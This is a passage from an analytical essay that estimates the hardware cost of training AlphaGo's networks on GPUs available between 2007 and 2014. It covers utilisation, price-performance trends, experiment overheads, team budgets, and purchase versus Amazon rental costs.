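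Staff probably cost more than the hardware and electricity combined. Cottier and colleagues put staff at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large language models, using a median of $330,000 a year for a full-time researcher and assuming that a typical contributor worked 20% of full time. On the same assumptions, the AlphaGo paper's 20 authors would amount to four full-time people and $1.3 million a year, hundreds of times the written-off cost of the imaginary cards. Researchers were paid less in 2010, but not by enough to change the comparison. A team would have needed those people in any year, so staff costs do little to show when the hardware became affordable, except that slower hardware keeps people waiting longer.

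### Two routes to the number of GPU-days

One way to estimate GPU-days on an older card is to divide the operation count by the speed the card could have achieved. The other is to multiply the GPU-days DeepMind reported by the ratio of its card's peak speed to the older card's. The second method needs no separate estimate of the older card's utilisation because it assumes the same utilisation as DeepMind's.

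The time AlphaGo's training would have taken on older cards depends on how much of their peak speed programmers could use. OpenAI usually assumes 33% for GPUs, and checked that figure wherever it could also count the operations. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made GPU training popular in 2012, took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 cards. Its operation count implies that the cards ran at 32% of their peak. The same calculation also gives 32% for VGG, a larger image network from 2014. A speech-recognition system reached about 60%, and a search over thousands of small networks reached only 24%. So on cards sold before 2015, good programmers got about a third of peak speed from image networks, which use the same kind of layers as AlphaGo.

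Converting the roughly 1,920 GPU-days of DeepMind's whole final run to older hardware depends on the peak speed of its cards, which are unidentified. If they matched the 4.96 trillion FLOP/s average peak of GPUs that researchers used in 2015, the hypothetical card would need five times as many GPU-days. If they resembled cards from 2012, it would need about 1.6 times as many.

| Method | Assumption | GPU-days on a card with a 1 trillion FLOP/s peak |
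|---|---|---|
| Dividing the operation count | 30% utilisation | 3,360 |
| Dividing the operation count | 10% utilisation | 10,070 |
| Scaling DeepMind's GPU-days | DeepMind used 2012 cards (1.58 trillion FLOP/s) | 3,030 |
| Scaling DeepMind's GPU-days | DeepMind used 2014 cards (3.35 trillion FLOP/s) | 6,430 |
| Scaling DeepMind's GPU-days | DeepMind used 2015 cards (4.96 trillion FLOP/s) | 9,520 |

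The range from 3,000 to 10,000 GPU-days comes from a single unknown, the fraction of its peak speed that an old card would have reached on a Go network. The lower end is more likely for a card from 2010 or later. If something other than arithmetic limited the speed of DeepMind's GPUs, such as moving data through memory, a chip with slower arithmetic would have lost a smaller share of its time to that limit. Older cards also tended to have faster memory relative to their arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2007 and 2025 the peak 32-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by 51% a year, while the rate at which they can read and write memory rose by only 23%. Much of that gap opened after 2017, when Nvidia added special units for multiplying matrices, so the effect on cards from before 2015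 would be smaller.

The upper end is more likely for the earliest cards, because their programmers had fewer ready-made routines. A team in 2007 might have done worse than 10% on its first attempt.

### How quickly arithmetic got cheaper

Price-performance is the peak FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It doubled every 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used in machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month.

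Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They found that performance per dollar rose by 31.3% a year at 32-bit precision and by 40.8% a year at 16-bit precision, which recent AI training often uses.

| Measure | Doubling time | Improvement over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.46 years | 7.2 times |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2.07 years | 10.4 times |
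| Epoch AI, best GPUs each month | 2.95 years | 5.2 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 6.7 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.0 years | 11 times |

The same arithmetic would therefore have cost roughly 7 to 10 times as much seven years earlier. The lower figure is probably more accurate for AlphaGo. Epoch AI suspects that machine-learning GPUs appear to improve faster partly because laboratories came to buy better cards, and the 95% confidence interval for their doubling time is 1.54 to 3.13 years, which implies an improvement of 5 to 23 times over seven years. The 16-bit trend is fast largely because of hardware that did not exist before 2016, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' 32-bit trend also includes a jump in 2020. They left about a third of the GPUs out of their price trends because they could not find reliable prices.

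Older estimates disagree much more. Epoch AI cites one from 2018 in which price-performance doubled every 1.5 years and another from 2019 in which it doubled every 4.4 years at 32-bit precision. At those rates, the arithmetic a GPU does in a day would have cost 25 times or 3 times as much seven years earlier, respectively. Epoch AI found errors in the 2018 estimate, which its makers later corrected. It has little confidence in the older work in general, because that work used smaller datasets and its results varied so widely.

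Nvidia released the Tesla K80, with a peak of 8 trillion FLOP/s, in November 2014 for $5,000. With Epoch AI's assumptions of 35% utilisation and a two-year write-off, AlphaGo's final run would take 360 GPU-days on it and cost about $2,500. Based on the trend, the run would have cost 7 to 10 times as much in late 2007, or $18,000 to $26,000. Including host computers and networking would roughly double that. At 10% utilisation, the total with these included would be $125,000 to $180,000.

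The estimate is crude because it uses a smooth trend line, while a team can buy only the cards that exist, and those improve in jumps. It also assumes that programmers in 2007 could use their hardware as well as programmers in 2014 could, which is probably false. Even so, it suggests that a company could have afforded the final run at the very beginning of general-purpose GPU computing, if the cards had enough memory and the software worked.

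### A worked example: Titan

The same method can price training on an actual machine from 2012. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a post by Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson for the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates the cost of training a model the size of Claude Opus, a current language model, on hardware from 1946, 2012 and 2026. It assumes that training takes 10²⁶ FLOPs. For 2012 it uses Titan, then the largest supercomputer in the world, with a peak of 2.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

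One estimate uses the Titan supercomputer, which cost $97 million, including an upgrade, and spreads that cost over the machine's seven-year life. It assumes that Titan drew 8,200 kilowatts at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, which adds about $30 million. At 25% utilisation, Titan would have performed about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOPs in its lifetime, at about $85 million per 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training the model would therefore cost about $8.5 billion in 2012 dollars, or $12 billion in today's.

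AlphaGo Fan's final run is more than a million times smaller. At Titan's rate it would have cost about $7,400 and used the whole machine for under four hours. No one could have trained it on the whole machine, because Titan had thousands of GPUs, and even the 50 that DeepMind used made each other's updates out of date. But using a small part of Titan for a few weeks would have cost the same per FLOP.

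The estimate's 25% utilisation and seven-year write-off both call for caution. MIT FutureTech took the 25% from the output of two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, which described it as historically reasonable, not from measurements on Titan. It falls between the 10% and 33% that fit other evidence on convolutional networks. At 10%, training AlphaGo Fan would have cost $18,500. Titan did run for seven years, but a company that replaces its hardware every two years would pay about three times as much, or $21,600 at 25% utilisation.

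MIT FutureTech bases its 2026 figure of $105 million on renting GPUs at $1.50 an hour with 40% utilisation. That is 114 times less than in 2012, but the ratio reflects changes in pricing method and utilisation as well as hardware progress. Brown and Fogelson conclude that inefficient hardware, more than a lack of investment, held AI back for most of its history. That conclusion is sensible for a model that would have cost billions in 2012, but it doesn't apply to AlphaGo Fan, whose final run would have cost less than a small car.

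### How much experiments add

Projects often spend far more on experiments than on the final run. For AlphaGo, the published work alone totals five or six times the final run. Developers of language and speech models have since disclosed figures that provide context.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that total computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence includes BLOOM and the OPT-175B team's statement that the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. More recent disclosures give higher numbers. Denain and Wu compared the cost of companies' released models with their total spending on research computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) attributes 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models, to development, including failed runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down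 the computation for Moshi, a speech model, by module and by phase of training.

| Project | Share that went to final runs | Total ÷ final run |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | about half | 2 |
| BLOOM | 37% | 2.7 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 5.6 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | 8 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10 |
| Moshi, by module and phase | 0.9% to 15.5% | 6 to 110 |

The company figures cover basic research and models that never came out, so they overstate the cost of a single project. They also count dollars rather than operations, which is an advantage for pricing a project because a team has to pay for idle GPUs too. Denain and Wu point out that GPUs sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

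The multiplier seems to depend on how much a team already knows. OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3 from OpenAI's published design, needed only about twice the computation of its largest run. OpenAI, which had no model to copy, spent ten times as much as its final runs cost. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments for this reason, but they consider the evidence inconclusive because one Chinese company, MiniMax, fits that expectation and another, Z.ai, doesn't.

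The estimates for 2007 to 2014 therefore multiply the final run's computation by 2 for a team that has AlphaGo's full recipe, and by 10 for a team that has to work it out. Both numbers are judgements. The factor of 2 allows for bugs, tests and one failed run. The factor of 10 is almost twice what DeepMind's published experiments suggest, to allow for failures that DeepMind never described. On the imaginary card at 30% utilisation, a team without the recipe would need 33,600 GPU-days, or more than 18 months on 60 cards.

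### How much a well-funded team could spend

Typical spending is a poor guide to what researchers could have spent. On Epoch AI's trend line for 124 notable systems, the hardware cost of a typical final training run was about $0.02 in mid-2009, less than a dollar in mid-2012 and about $80,000 in mid-2022. The early sums reflect what a few cards in a laboratory could do in a few days, and even a modest grant would have covered far more.

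Larger budgets existed. In 2012, the United States government was willing to pay $97 million for Titan, a single general-purpose scientific machine. IBM had also funded machines built to win a game, including Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

Other documented budgets are from after 2015. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* cites Hassabis as saying that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware that cost up to $35 million and was also used for other projects. In 2018, OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars. BLOOM, a large public research project, spent $3 million on computation.

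| Budget level | Spending on computing | Comparable budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | $100,000 | None documented; an assumption |
| Well-funded team | $1 million to $10 million | BLOOM; the largest training runs of 2018 |
| Flagship project | $35 million to $100 million | DeepMind's shared hardware for AlphaGo Zero; Titan |

A well-funded team is thus one that can spend $1 million to $10 million on computing, not counting salaries. That is 1% to 10% of Titan's price, so a large technology company could have afforded it at any time between 2007 and 2014 if it had considered Go important enough. $1 million would buy about 990 of the hypothetical $500 cards, including host computers and networking. These cards could complete the 33,600 GPU-days of a project without the recipe in about five weeks, if the team had enough separate experiments to keep them all busy.

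## The first programmable GPUs, 2007 to 2009

By the summer of 2008, a team could buy something close to the hypothetical $500 card. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a video game card, cost $649 and had an advertised peak of 933 billion FLOP/s. About 90 of them, with computers to hold them, would have cost about $120,000 and could probably have completed AlphaGo Fan's final run in two months. The team would have had to write most of the software itself.

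### Advertised and usable speed

Until late 2006, using a graphics chip for other arithmetic usually meant writing the calculation as if it were drawing a picture. Nvidia then announced CUDA, a version of the C programming language for its chips. Beyond3D's *A Brief History of CUDA* dates the public test version to February 2007. It handled only 32-bit numbers, which were not precise enough for many scientists but are for a network like AlphaGo's. In June Nvidia launched Tesla, a line of cards for scientific work. The Register's *Nvidia GPGPU line sparks into life with Tesla* (2007) called the launch partly a rebranding, because the first card, the C870, was essentially a GeForce 8800 without video outputs.

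| Card | On sale | Advertised peak (FLOP/s) | Usable peak (FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla C870 | mid-2007 | 518 billion | 346 billion | 1.5 GB | 77 GB/s | $1,499 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | June 2008 | 933 billion | 622 billion | 1 GB | 142 GB/s | $649 |
| Tesla C1060 | August 2008 | 933 billion | 622 billion | 4 GB | 102 GB/s | $1,699 |

Beyond3D gives a lower price for the C870, $1,299. The two cards from 2008, the GTX 280 (Guru3D) and the C1060 (NVIDIA, 2008), each have 240 processors running at 1.296 GHz. At the price reported by Computer Graphics World (2008), the C1060 cost 2.6 times as much as the GTX 280. It had more memory but was no faster.

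The usable peak is lower than the advertised one because of how Nvidia counted operations. Each processor can do a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle, which is 2 FLOPs. Nvidia also counted a second multiplication, done by a neighbouring unit, making 3. For the C870, 128 processors × 1.35 billion cycles per second × 3 gives 518 billion FLOP/s, while using 2 gives 346 billion. Beyond3D called the extra operation the "missing MUL" and wrote that nobody outside Nvidia knew when a program could use it. The extra multiplication would hardly help a neural network, since nearly all the work consists of multiplications that each need an addition. The slowest card in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data has a peak of 350 billion FLOP/s, which fits the C870 only without the extra multiplication.

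The other limit was memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write the card's memory. Passing a 3-by-3 filter over one plane of the Go board takes 9 multiplications and 9 additions at each point. If the chip fetches each point's value once per filter, it reads 4 bytes for every 18 FLOPs. At its usable peak, the GTX 280 would then need 138 of its 142 GB/s, and the C870 would need all of its 77. The C1060 would also need 138 GB/s but has only 102, so it would spend at least a quarter of its time waiting for data. A program can reduce these reads by applying many filters to each value before discarding it, but that takes careful programming because the fast memory next to each group of eight processors holds only 16 kilobytes.

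### Why the network fits in memory

Training needs room for the weights, the corrections to the weights, the output of every layer (the activations), and the errors that the backward pass computes at each layer. For AlphaGo Fan's policy network with a minibatch of 16 positions, stored as 4-byte numbers, that comes to:

- Weights: 3.9 million × 4 bytes ≈ 16 MB, and as much again for the corrections.
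- Activations: 12 layers × 192 filters × 361 points × 4 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB per position, or 53 MB for 16.
- Errors: another 53 MB, if the program keeps them for every layer.

The total is about 140 MB, a seventh of the GTX 280's memory. The value network, with 32 positions per minibatch, needs about 250 MB. A network the size of AlphaGo Lee's would need about 340 MB with the same minibatch size. All three fit on the smallest card in the table.

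Each update in the self-play stage covers 128 games. If the network learns from 150 of its own moves per game, that makes 19,200 positions, whose activations would fill 64 GB. The card doesn't have to hold them all at once, because the correction for the whole update is the sum of the corrections for each position. It can process 16 positions at a time and keep a running total.

Image recognition needs far more memory than Go. VGG, a 2014 image network, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, 139 times as many points as on a Go board. Its first layer alone stores 12.8 MB per picture, almost four times as much as all the layers of AlphaGo's policy network store for one position. Researchers also train image networks on minibatches of a hundred or more pictures, while DeepMind used 16 positions. A GTX 280 could have held about 140 Go positions at once, so a team could have used a larger minibatch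 if that kept the card busier.

### Where the training positions go

AlphaGo's 28.4 million human positions don't fit in the card's memory. Each position consists of 48 planes of 361 points. At one bit per point, a position takes 2.2 kilobytes and the whole set takes 62 GB. The program can generate the rotations and reflections during training instead of storing them.

NVIDIA's *Guide to Building Your Own Tesla Personal Supercomputer System* describes a suitable machine of the period, with four C1060 cards, a four-core processor, 16 GB of memory and a 640 GB disk. The positions would fill about a tenth of the disk, but they would need four times as much memory as the machine has. A hard disk can do only about a hundred random reads a second, which would barely keep up with four cards. The simple solution is to shuffle the positions once and then read them in order.

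Moving positions from the computer to the card takes almost no time compared with training on them, because each position is a small amount of data that needs a lot of arithmetic. A position takes up 69 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers, and training on it takes 8.4 billion FLOPs. At 30% of its usable peak, a GTX 280 processes 22 positions a second, or 1.5 MB/s. The connection to the card carries at most 5 to 6 GB/s, according to NVIDIA, and about half that with four cards installed.

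The network between machines is a tighter limit, because each card exchanges corrections and new weights with the others after every minibatch. Four cards at that speed would send about 86 MB/s and receive as much, while gigabit Ethernet, the ordinary wired network of the time, carries at most 125 MB/s each way. Adding up the corrections from all four cards before sending them would cut the traffic to a quarter, but training would then make fewer, larger updates, an untested change to DeepMind's recipe.

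### Writing the software

A programmer in 2008 had the basic tools. NVIDIA's data sheet for the C1060 (2008) lists a C compiler, a debugger and a profiler. People had downloaded the compiler more than 60,000 times by June of that year, according to Computer Graphics World. Digital Engineering's *NVIDIA Delivers the Personal Supercomputer* also mentions libraries for linear algebra and common parallel operations. None of these was a library for neural networks, so each group wrote its own code for convolutions, which slide a filter across a board or an image.

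The best evidence of what such a group could achieve comes from Stanford. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a GTX 280 to train restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that find patterns in unlabelled data by learning to reconstruct it. They compared the card with a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor running a highly optimised library. Processing one example takes about 10 FLOPs per weight (three passes through the weights and two sums for the weight update), so the card's speed can be calculated from their timings.

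| Network (inputs × hidden units) | GPU time per million examples | Speed-up over the dual-core CPU | Implied GPU speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 39 s | 12.9 | 150 billion |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 184 s | 16.2 | 230 billion |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 1,376 s | 68.0 | 270 billion |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 1,726 s | 72.6 | 260 billion |
| 20,736 × 49,152, in patches | 3,415 s | 9.4 | 80 billion |
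| 36,864 × 92,928, in patches | 6,435 s | 10.1 | 80 billion |

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speed-ups to larger matrices, which give the GPU more work to do in parallel. But between the smallest and largest fully connected networks, the GPU's speed rose by a factor of only 1.7, while the CPU became 3.3 times slower per operation. Most of the increase in speed-up, from 13 to 73 times, therefore came from the CPU slowing down. On sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a mix of a few building blocks, the GPU was 5 to 15 times faster than the CPU.

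The achieved speeds matter more than the speed-ups for estimating AlphaGo's cost. They range from 13% to 43% of the GTX 280's usable peak. The low figures come from networks in which each patch of the image has its own small weight matrix, so the card performs many small multiplications. A program training a Go network can avoid this by copying the 1,728 inputs that each filter sees at each point into one row of a matrix. A minibatch of 16 positions gives 5,776 rows, and one multiplication by the weights then computes the whole layer. The copy takes 40 MB, and Nvidia's linear algebra library does the arithmetic. A utilisation of 30% is therefore plausible for a competent team, and 10% is a cautious lower limit.

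Raina and colleagues also wrote a convolution by hand, which ran more than 100 times faster than one in ordinary C. They tested it with 16-by-16-pixel filters, which require 512 FLOPs for each value fetched. AlphaGo's 3-by-3 filters require only 18, so the same code would probably have run much more slowly on a Go network.

They warned that moving data between the computer and the card is often the main bottleneck. In their example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, of which they attribute only 0.5% to the arithmetic. That share is too low, since 2 billion FLOPs take at least 2 milliseconds at the card's advertised peak, but the transfers clearly dominated. Their remedy was to keep the weights on the card permanently and send examples in large blocks, which would suit Go as well.

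### Go networks and game records in 2008

Researchers were already training networks with as many weights as AlphaGo's. Raina and colleagues list four published deep belief networks with between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Deep belief networks are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. AlphaGo's policy network needs far more arithmetic than these because it uses each weight at all 361 points of the board.

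The Go networks of the time were much smaller than AlphaGo's. In *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2008), Sutskever and Nair trained networks to predict the moves in professional games. Their best single network had fewer than 10,000 weights and predicted 34% of the moves, and a combination of several networks reached 36.9%. Even if every weight applied at every point on the board, one forward pass would take about 7 million FLOPs, almost 400 times fewer than AlphaGo's. Six years later, Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver trained a 12-layer network that predicted 55% of expert moves (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014).

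The hardware of 2008 allowed much larger experiments than this. In one month, a single GTX 280 at 30% utilisation could have trained AlphaGo's full policy network on 58 million positions, about twice the number in DeepMind's set of human games. DeepMind's network processed 94 times as many during training, and it is unknown how well it would have predicted moves after 1/94 of that. But the trial would have required only a $649 card and a computer, and it might have shown whether bigger networks were worth pursuing. It could also have failed for reasons unrelated to speed, because the methods that made deep networks easier to train were only just appearing.

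A team in 2008 would also have had fewer games to learn from. AlphaGo's 28.4 million positions came from about 160,000 games on the KGS server, which opened in 2000. If strong amateurs had played there at a steady rate until 2015, about 90,000 of those games would have existed by the end of 2008. The true number was probably lower, perhaps 70,000, because a new server has few strong players. Those 70,000 games would have supplied about 12 million positions. Training for as many steps as DeepMind did would have shown the network each position, in each of its eight orientations, about 55 times instead of 24, increasing the risk that it memorised the games.

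The shortage of games would not have prevented the training. Professional game records were available, and Sutskever and Nair trained on them, as did Maddison and colleagues. The value network trained on self-play games, so it needed no human records of its own. Having fewer games also doesn't change the cost, which depends on the number of training steps.

### The price in 2008

The cheapest way to get the computing power was to put GTX 280s in ordinary computers. NVIDIA's guide lists its machine with four C1060s at about $8,500. The cards cost $1,699 each, which leaves about $1,700 for everything else, so the same machine with four GTX 280s would cost about $4,300. Its 1,350-watt power supply would be enough, because each GTX 280 draws up to 236 watts, according to AnandTech. Adding 23% for the network brings the total to about $1,320 per card.

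The table uses both methods of counting GPU-days for the whole final run of AlphaGo Fan. The last column is the cost of the hardware, written off over two years, plus electricity at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour.

| Method | GPU-days | Cards for a two-month run | Cost to buy | Cost written off, with electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count, 30% utilisation | 5,400 | 90 | $120,000 | $12,000 |
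| Operation count, 10% utilisation | 16,200 | 270 | $360,000 | $36,000 |
| DeepMind's GPU-days, if it used 2012 cards | 4,900 | 82 | $110,000 | $11,000 |
| DeepMind's GPU-days, if it used 2014 cards | 10,300 | 172 | $230,000 | $23,000 |
| DeepMind's GPU-days, if it used 2015 cards | 15,300 | 255 | $340,000 | $34,000 |

The two methods give nearly the same range. The Stanford measurements suggest the lower half is more likely, since the fastest implies 3,800 GPU-days and the slowest 12,000.

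Training on more than about 100 cards would also have wasted work, because DeepMind discarded any correction more than 100 updates out of date. With 270 cards working separately, most corrections would have been discarded. If the four cards in each machine split a minibatch of 16 between them, the 270 cards would behave like 68 workers, which is close to DeepMind's 50. Any number of cards could play the games for the value network, because each game is independent.

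During self-play, the CPUs must also prepare the input planes for about 9 billion positions. Self-play would take about 17 days of the two-month run on 90 cards, so the four-core CPUs in 23 machines would have 15 milliseconds of processor time for each position, which is probably plenty.

A year earlier, the training would have cost about three times as much. On the C870 it would have taken 9,700 GPU-days at 30% utilisation, or two months on 162 cards. Buying the cards with host computers and a network would have cost about $380,000. Depreciation over those two months plus electricity comes to $34,000, close to the $36,000 to $52,000 that the long-run price trend predicts for late 2007, including hosts and networking. The GTX 280 was cheaper than the trend predicts because it was a consumer product. It offered about 1 billion usable FLOP/s per dollar, compared with 0.23 billion for the C870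 and only 1.6 billion for the Tesla K80 in late 2014.

A team with AlphaGo's recipe would need about twice the computing of the final run, or 10,800 GPU-days at 30% utilisation. The same 90 cards would finish in four months, at a written-off cost of $24,000. A team without the recipe would need ten times the computing of the final run, or 54,000 GPU-days. That would take 90 cards 20 months, or 450 cards four months if the experiments could run side by side. The 450 cards would cost about $600,000, and at 10% utilisation they would need a year. In 2008 a well-funded team could have paid for the computing even without the recipe, and it would have cost less than a year's salaries for a group like DeepMind's.

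AlphaGo Lee's cost is much less certain. The table assumes a run of five months, the time between the two matches, on GTX 280s at 30% utilisation.

| Computation for AlphaGo Lee | GPU-days | Cards for a five-month run | Cost to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 5×10²⁰ FLOPs | 31,000 | 210 | $270,000 |
| Central, 2×10²¹ FLOPs | 124,000 | 830 | $1.1 million |
| High, 10²² FLOPs | 620,000 | 4,100 | $5.5 million |

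At 10% utilisation the same runs would cost between $800,000 and $16 million. Most of the computation is self-play, so it could be spread over thousands of cards, though they would be expensive. A well-funded team could afford the central estimate at either utilisation. The high estimate at 10% would have required a budget similar to those of government supercomputers.

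## Faster cards and deep networks that trained, 2010 to 2012

Two years after the GTX 280 came out, a $499 card had two and a half times its usable speed. From November 2010 a team could also rent GPUs by the hour. At that point AlphaGo Fan's final run would have cost about $40,000 on bought cards or about $80,000 on rented ones. Between 2010 and 2012 researchers also published most of the know-how needed to train a 13-layer network, which a team in 2008 would have had to discover for itself.

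### The cards

| Card | On sale | Peak (FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 480 | March 2010 | 1.34 trillion | 1.5 GB | 177 GB/s | $499 |
| Tesla C2050 | mid-2010 | 1.03 trillion | 3 GB | 144 GB/s | $2,499 |
| GeForce GTX 580 | November 2010 | 1.58 trillion | 1.5 or 3 GB | 192 GB/s | $499 |
| GeForce GTX 680 | March 2012 | 3.09 trillion | 2 GB | 192 GB/s | $499 |

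The Tesla M2050 is a C2050 without its own fan, made for servers. For these cards Nvidia stopped counting the extra multiplication that had inflated its 2008 figures, so the advertised peak is usable. The GTX 580 has 512 processors running at 1.544 GHz, each doing two floating-point operations per cycle, which gives 1.58 trillion FLOP/s.

The C2050 cost five times as much as a GTX 580 and was a third slower at 32-bit precision. Its higher price paid for fast 64-bit arithmetic and error-correcting memory. Neural networks need neither, so a team buying cards for Go would have chosen gaming cards.

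The GTX 680 doubled the GTX 580's peak speed but kept the same memory bandwidth, 192 GB/s. At that bandwidth, a program that fetches each value again for every 3-by-3 filter reaches at most about 870 billion FLOP/s, which is 55% of the GTX 580's peak and 28% of the GTX 680's. Such a program would run no faster on the newer card.

Reusing data was easier than in 2008. On a GTX 280, the programmer had to manage the small fast memory beside the processors by hand. Nvidia's 2010 generation, Fermi, added caches, which are fast memories that keep recently used data automatically. Each group of 32 processors had 64 kilobytes of fast memory, part of it cache, and all the groups shared another 768 kilobytes of cache. The output of a 192-filter layer for one position takes 277 kilobytes, so the shared cache could hold both a layer's input and its output while the card applied the filters.

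Fermi also introduced the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, earlier cards rounded twice. Rounding once improves accuracy but not speed, because both versions count as two operations. The added accuracy hardly matters for a Go network, since randomly drawing 16 positions at a time introduces far more noise than rounding does.

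### Renting from Amazon

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, began renting GPUs in November 2010. Its *New EC2 Instance Type* gives the price as $2.10 an hour, or $1.05 per GPU-hour, for a machine with two M2050s, two quad-core processors, 22 GB of memory and a 10-gigabit network connection.

The announcement puts each machine at slightly more than a trillion FLOP/s, but this is the 64-bit figure. All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud* (2010), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, adds that each card reaches about a trillion on its own at 32-bit precision. The exact figure for an M2050 is 1.03 trillion. At 30% utilisation it achieves 0.31 trillion FLOP/s, and the final run takes:

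8.7×10¹⁹ FLOPs ÷ (0.31 trillion FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 78,000 GPU-hours.

At $1.05 an hour, that costs $82,000. The table repeats the calculation at other utilisation rates and multiplies by 2 for a team with the recipe and by 10 for a team without it.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Final run | Project with the recipe | Project without the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 235,000 | $246,000 | $490,000 | $2.5 million |
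| 20% | 117,000 | $123,000 | $250,000 | $1.2 million |
| 30% | 78,000 | $82,000 | $160,000 | $820,000 |
| 40% | 59,000 | $62,000 | $120,000 | $620,000 |

Scaling DeepMind's own GPU-days to an M2050 gives $74,000 to $233,000 for the final run, depending on which cards DeepMind used. The lower part of the range is more likely because AlexNet reached 32% of peak on GTX 580s, which are from the same generation as the M2050, and three of its five convolutional layers use 3-by-3 filters like AlphaGo's.

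Finishing the final run in two months at 30% utilisation would take 54 cards, or 27 of Amazon's two-card machines. Amazon limited each account to eight machines by default, and with eight the run would take almost seven months. But AWS said the limit was there to help it learn what customers needed and wasn't a technical constraint. Some customers were already running 128 or more of a similar machine without GPUs, so a team could probably have got 27 by asking.

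The machines were otherwise suited to the job. Each had 1,690 GB of disk space, and the human positions would have taken up 62 GB. While the cards played the 30 million games over 17 days, the processors in 27 machines would have had about 36 milliseconds of core time per position to prepare the input planes.

The two GPUs in Amazon's machine added only $0.50 to its hourly rent. Network Computing's *Amazon Launches Supercomputing In The Cloud* reports that Amazon charged $1.60 an hour for its comparable machine without GPUs. At 25 cents per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost about $20,000.

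### Buying in 2010 and 2012

Each $499 card costs about $1,140 installed, with the same host computers and network allowance as for the GTX 280s. The table shows the cost of a two-month final run.

| Card | Cards needed at 30% | Cost to buy | Cards needed at 10% | Cost to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 480, early 2010 | 42 | $48,000 | 125 | $142,000 |
| GTX 580, late 2010 | 36 | $41,000 | 106 | $121,000 |
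| GTX 680, 2012 | 18 | $21,000 | 54 | $62,000 |

An installed GTX 580 cost as much as 45 days' rent on an M2050 and was 50% faster, so owning was cheaper for any run longer than about a month. With the cards' cost spread over two years and electricity included, the final run on GTX 580s comes to about $4,200, a twentieth of the rental price. This understates the cost of owning unless the team finds other work for the cards for the remaining 22 months.

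NVIDIA's *GPU Supercomputing Now Available On Demand From Amazon Web Services* (2010) presented renting as a way to avoid the upfront cost that had limited GPU supercomputers to government and university centres and businesses that could afford a large investment. AlphaGo Fan needed too few cards for upfront cost to be the obstacle. All Things Distributed gives another reason to rent, which is that companies saw buying GPUs as risky while the technology changed so quickly. It did change quickly, as the GTX 680 came out sixteen months after the GTX 580 with almost twice the peak speed for the same $499.

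The estimate for the GTX 680 is the least certain in the table because of the card's memory bandwidth. If it ran a Go network no faster than a GTX 580, the final run would still have cost $41,000 in 2012. A team renting in late 2012 would have paid about $47,000 if rental prices had fallen in line with the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for price-performance, though Amazon was not obliged to pass those gains on.

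A project without the recipe would have needed about 20 months on 36 GTX 580s at 30% utilisation. About 180 cards could have done the same work in four months for $200,000, a third of what it would have cost in 2008.

AlphaGo Lee also came within reach. The table assumes 30% utilisation and a five-month run on bought cards.

| Computation for AlphaGo Lee | Rented M2050s | GTX 580s needed | Cost to buy |
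|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 5×10²⁰ FLOPs | $470,000 | 81 | $92,000 |
| Central, 2×10²¹ FLOPs | $1.9 million | 325 | $370,000 |
| High, 10²² FLOPs | $9.4 million | 1,630 | $1.9 million |

At 10% utilisation every price triples. The hardware would then cost about $1.1 million for the central estimate and about $5.5 million for the high one. A well-funded team, as defined earlier, could have paid for either. In 2012 the same runs would have cost about half as much on GTX 680s, if the newer cards reached the same utilisation.

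### GPUs that institutions already owned

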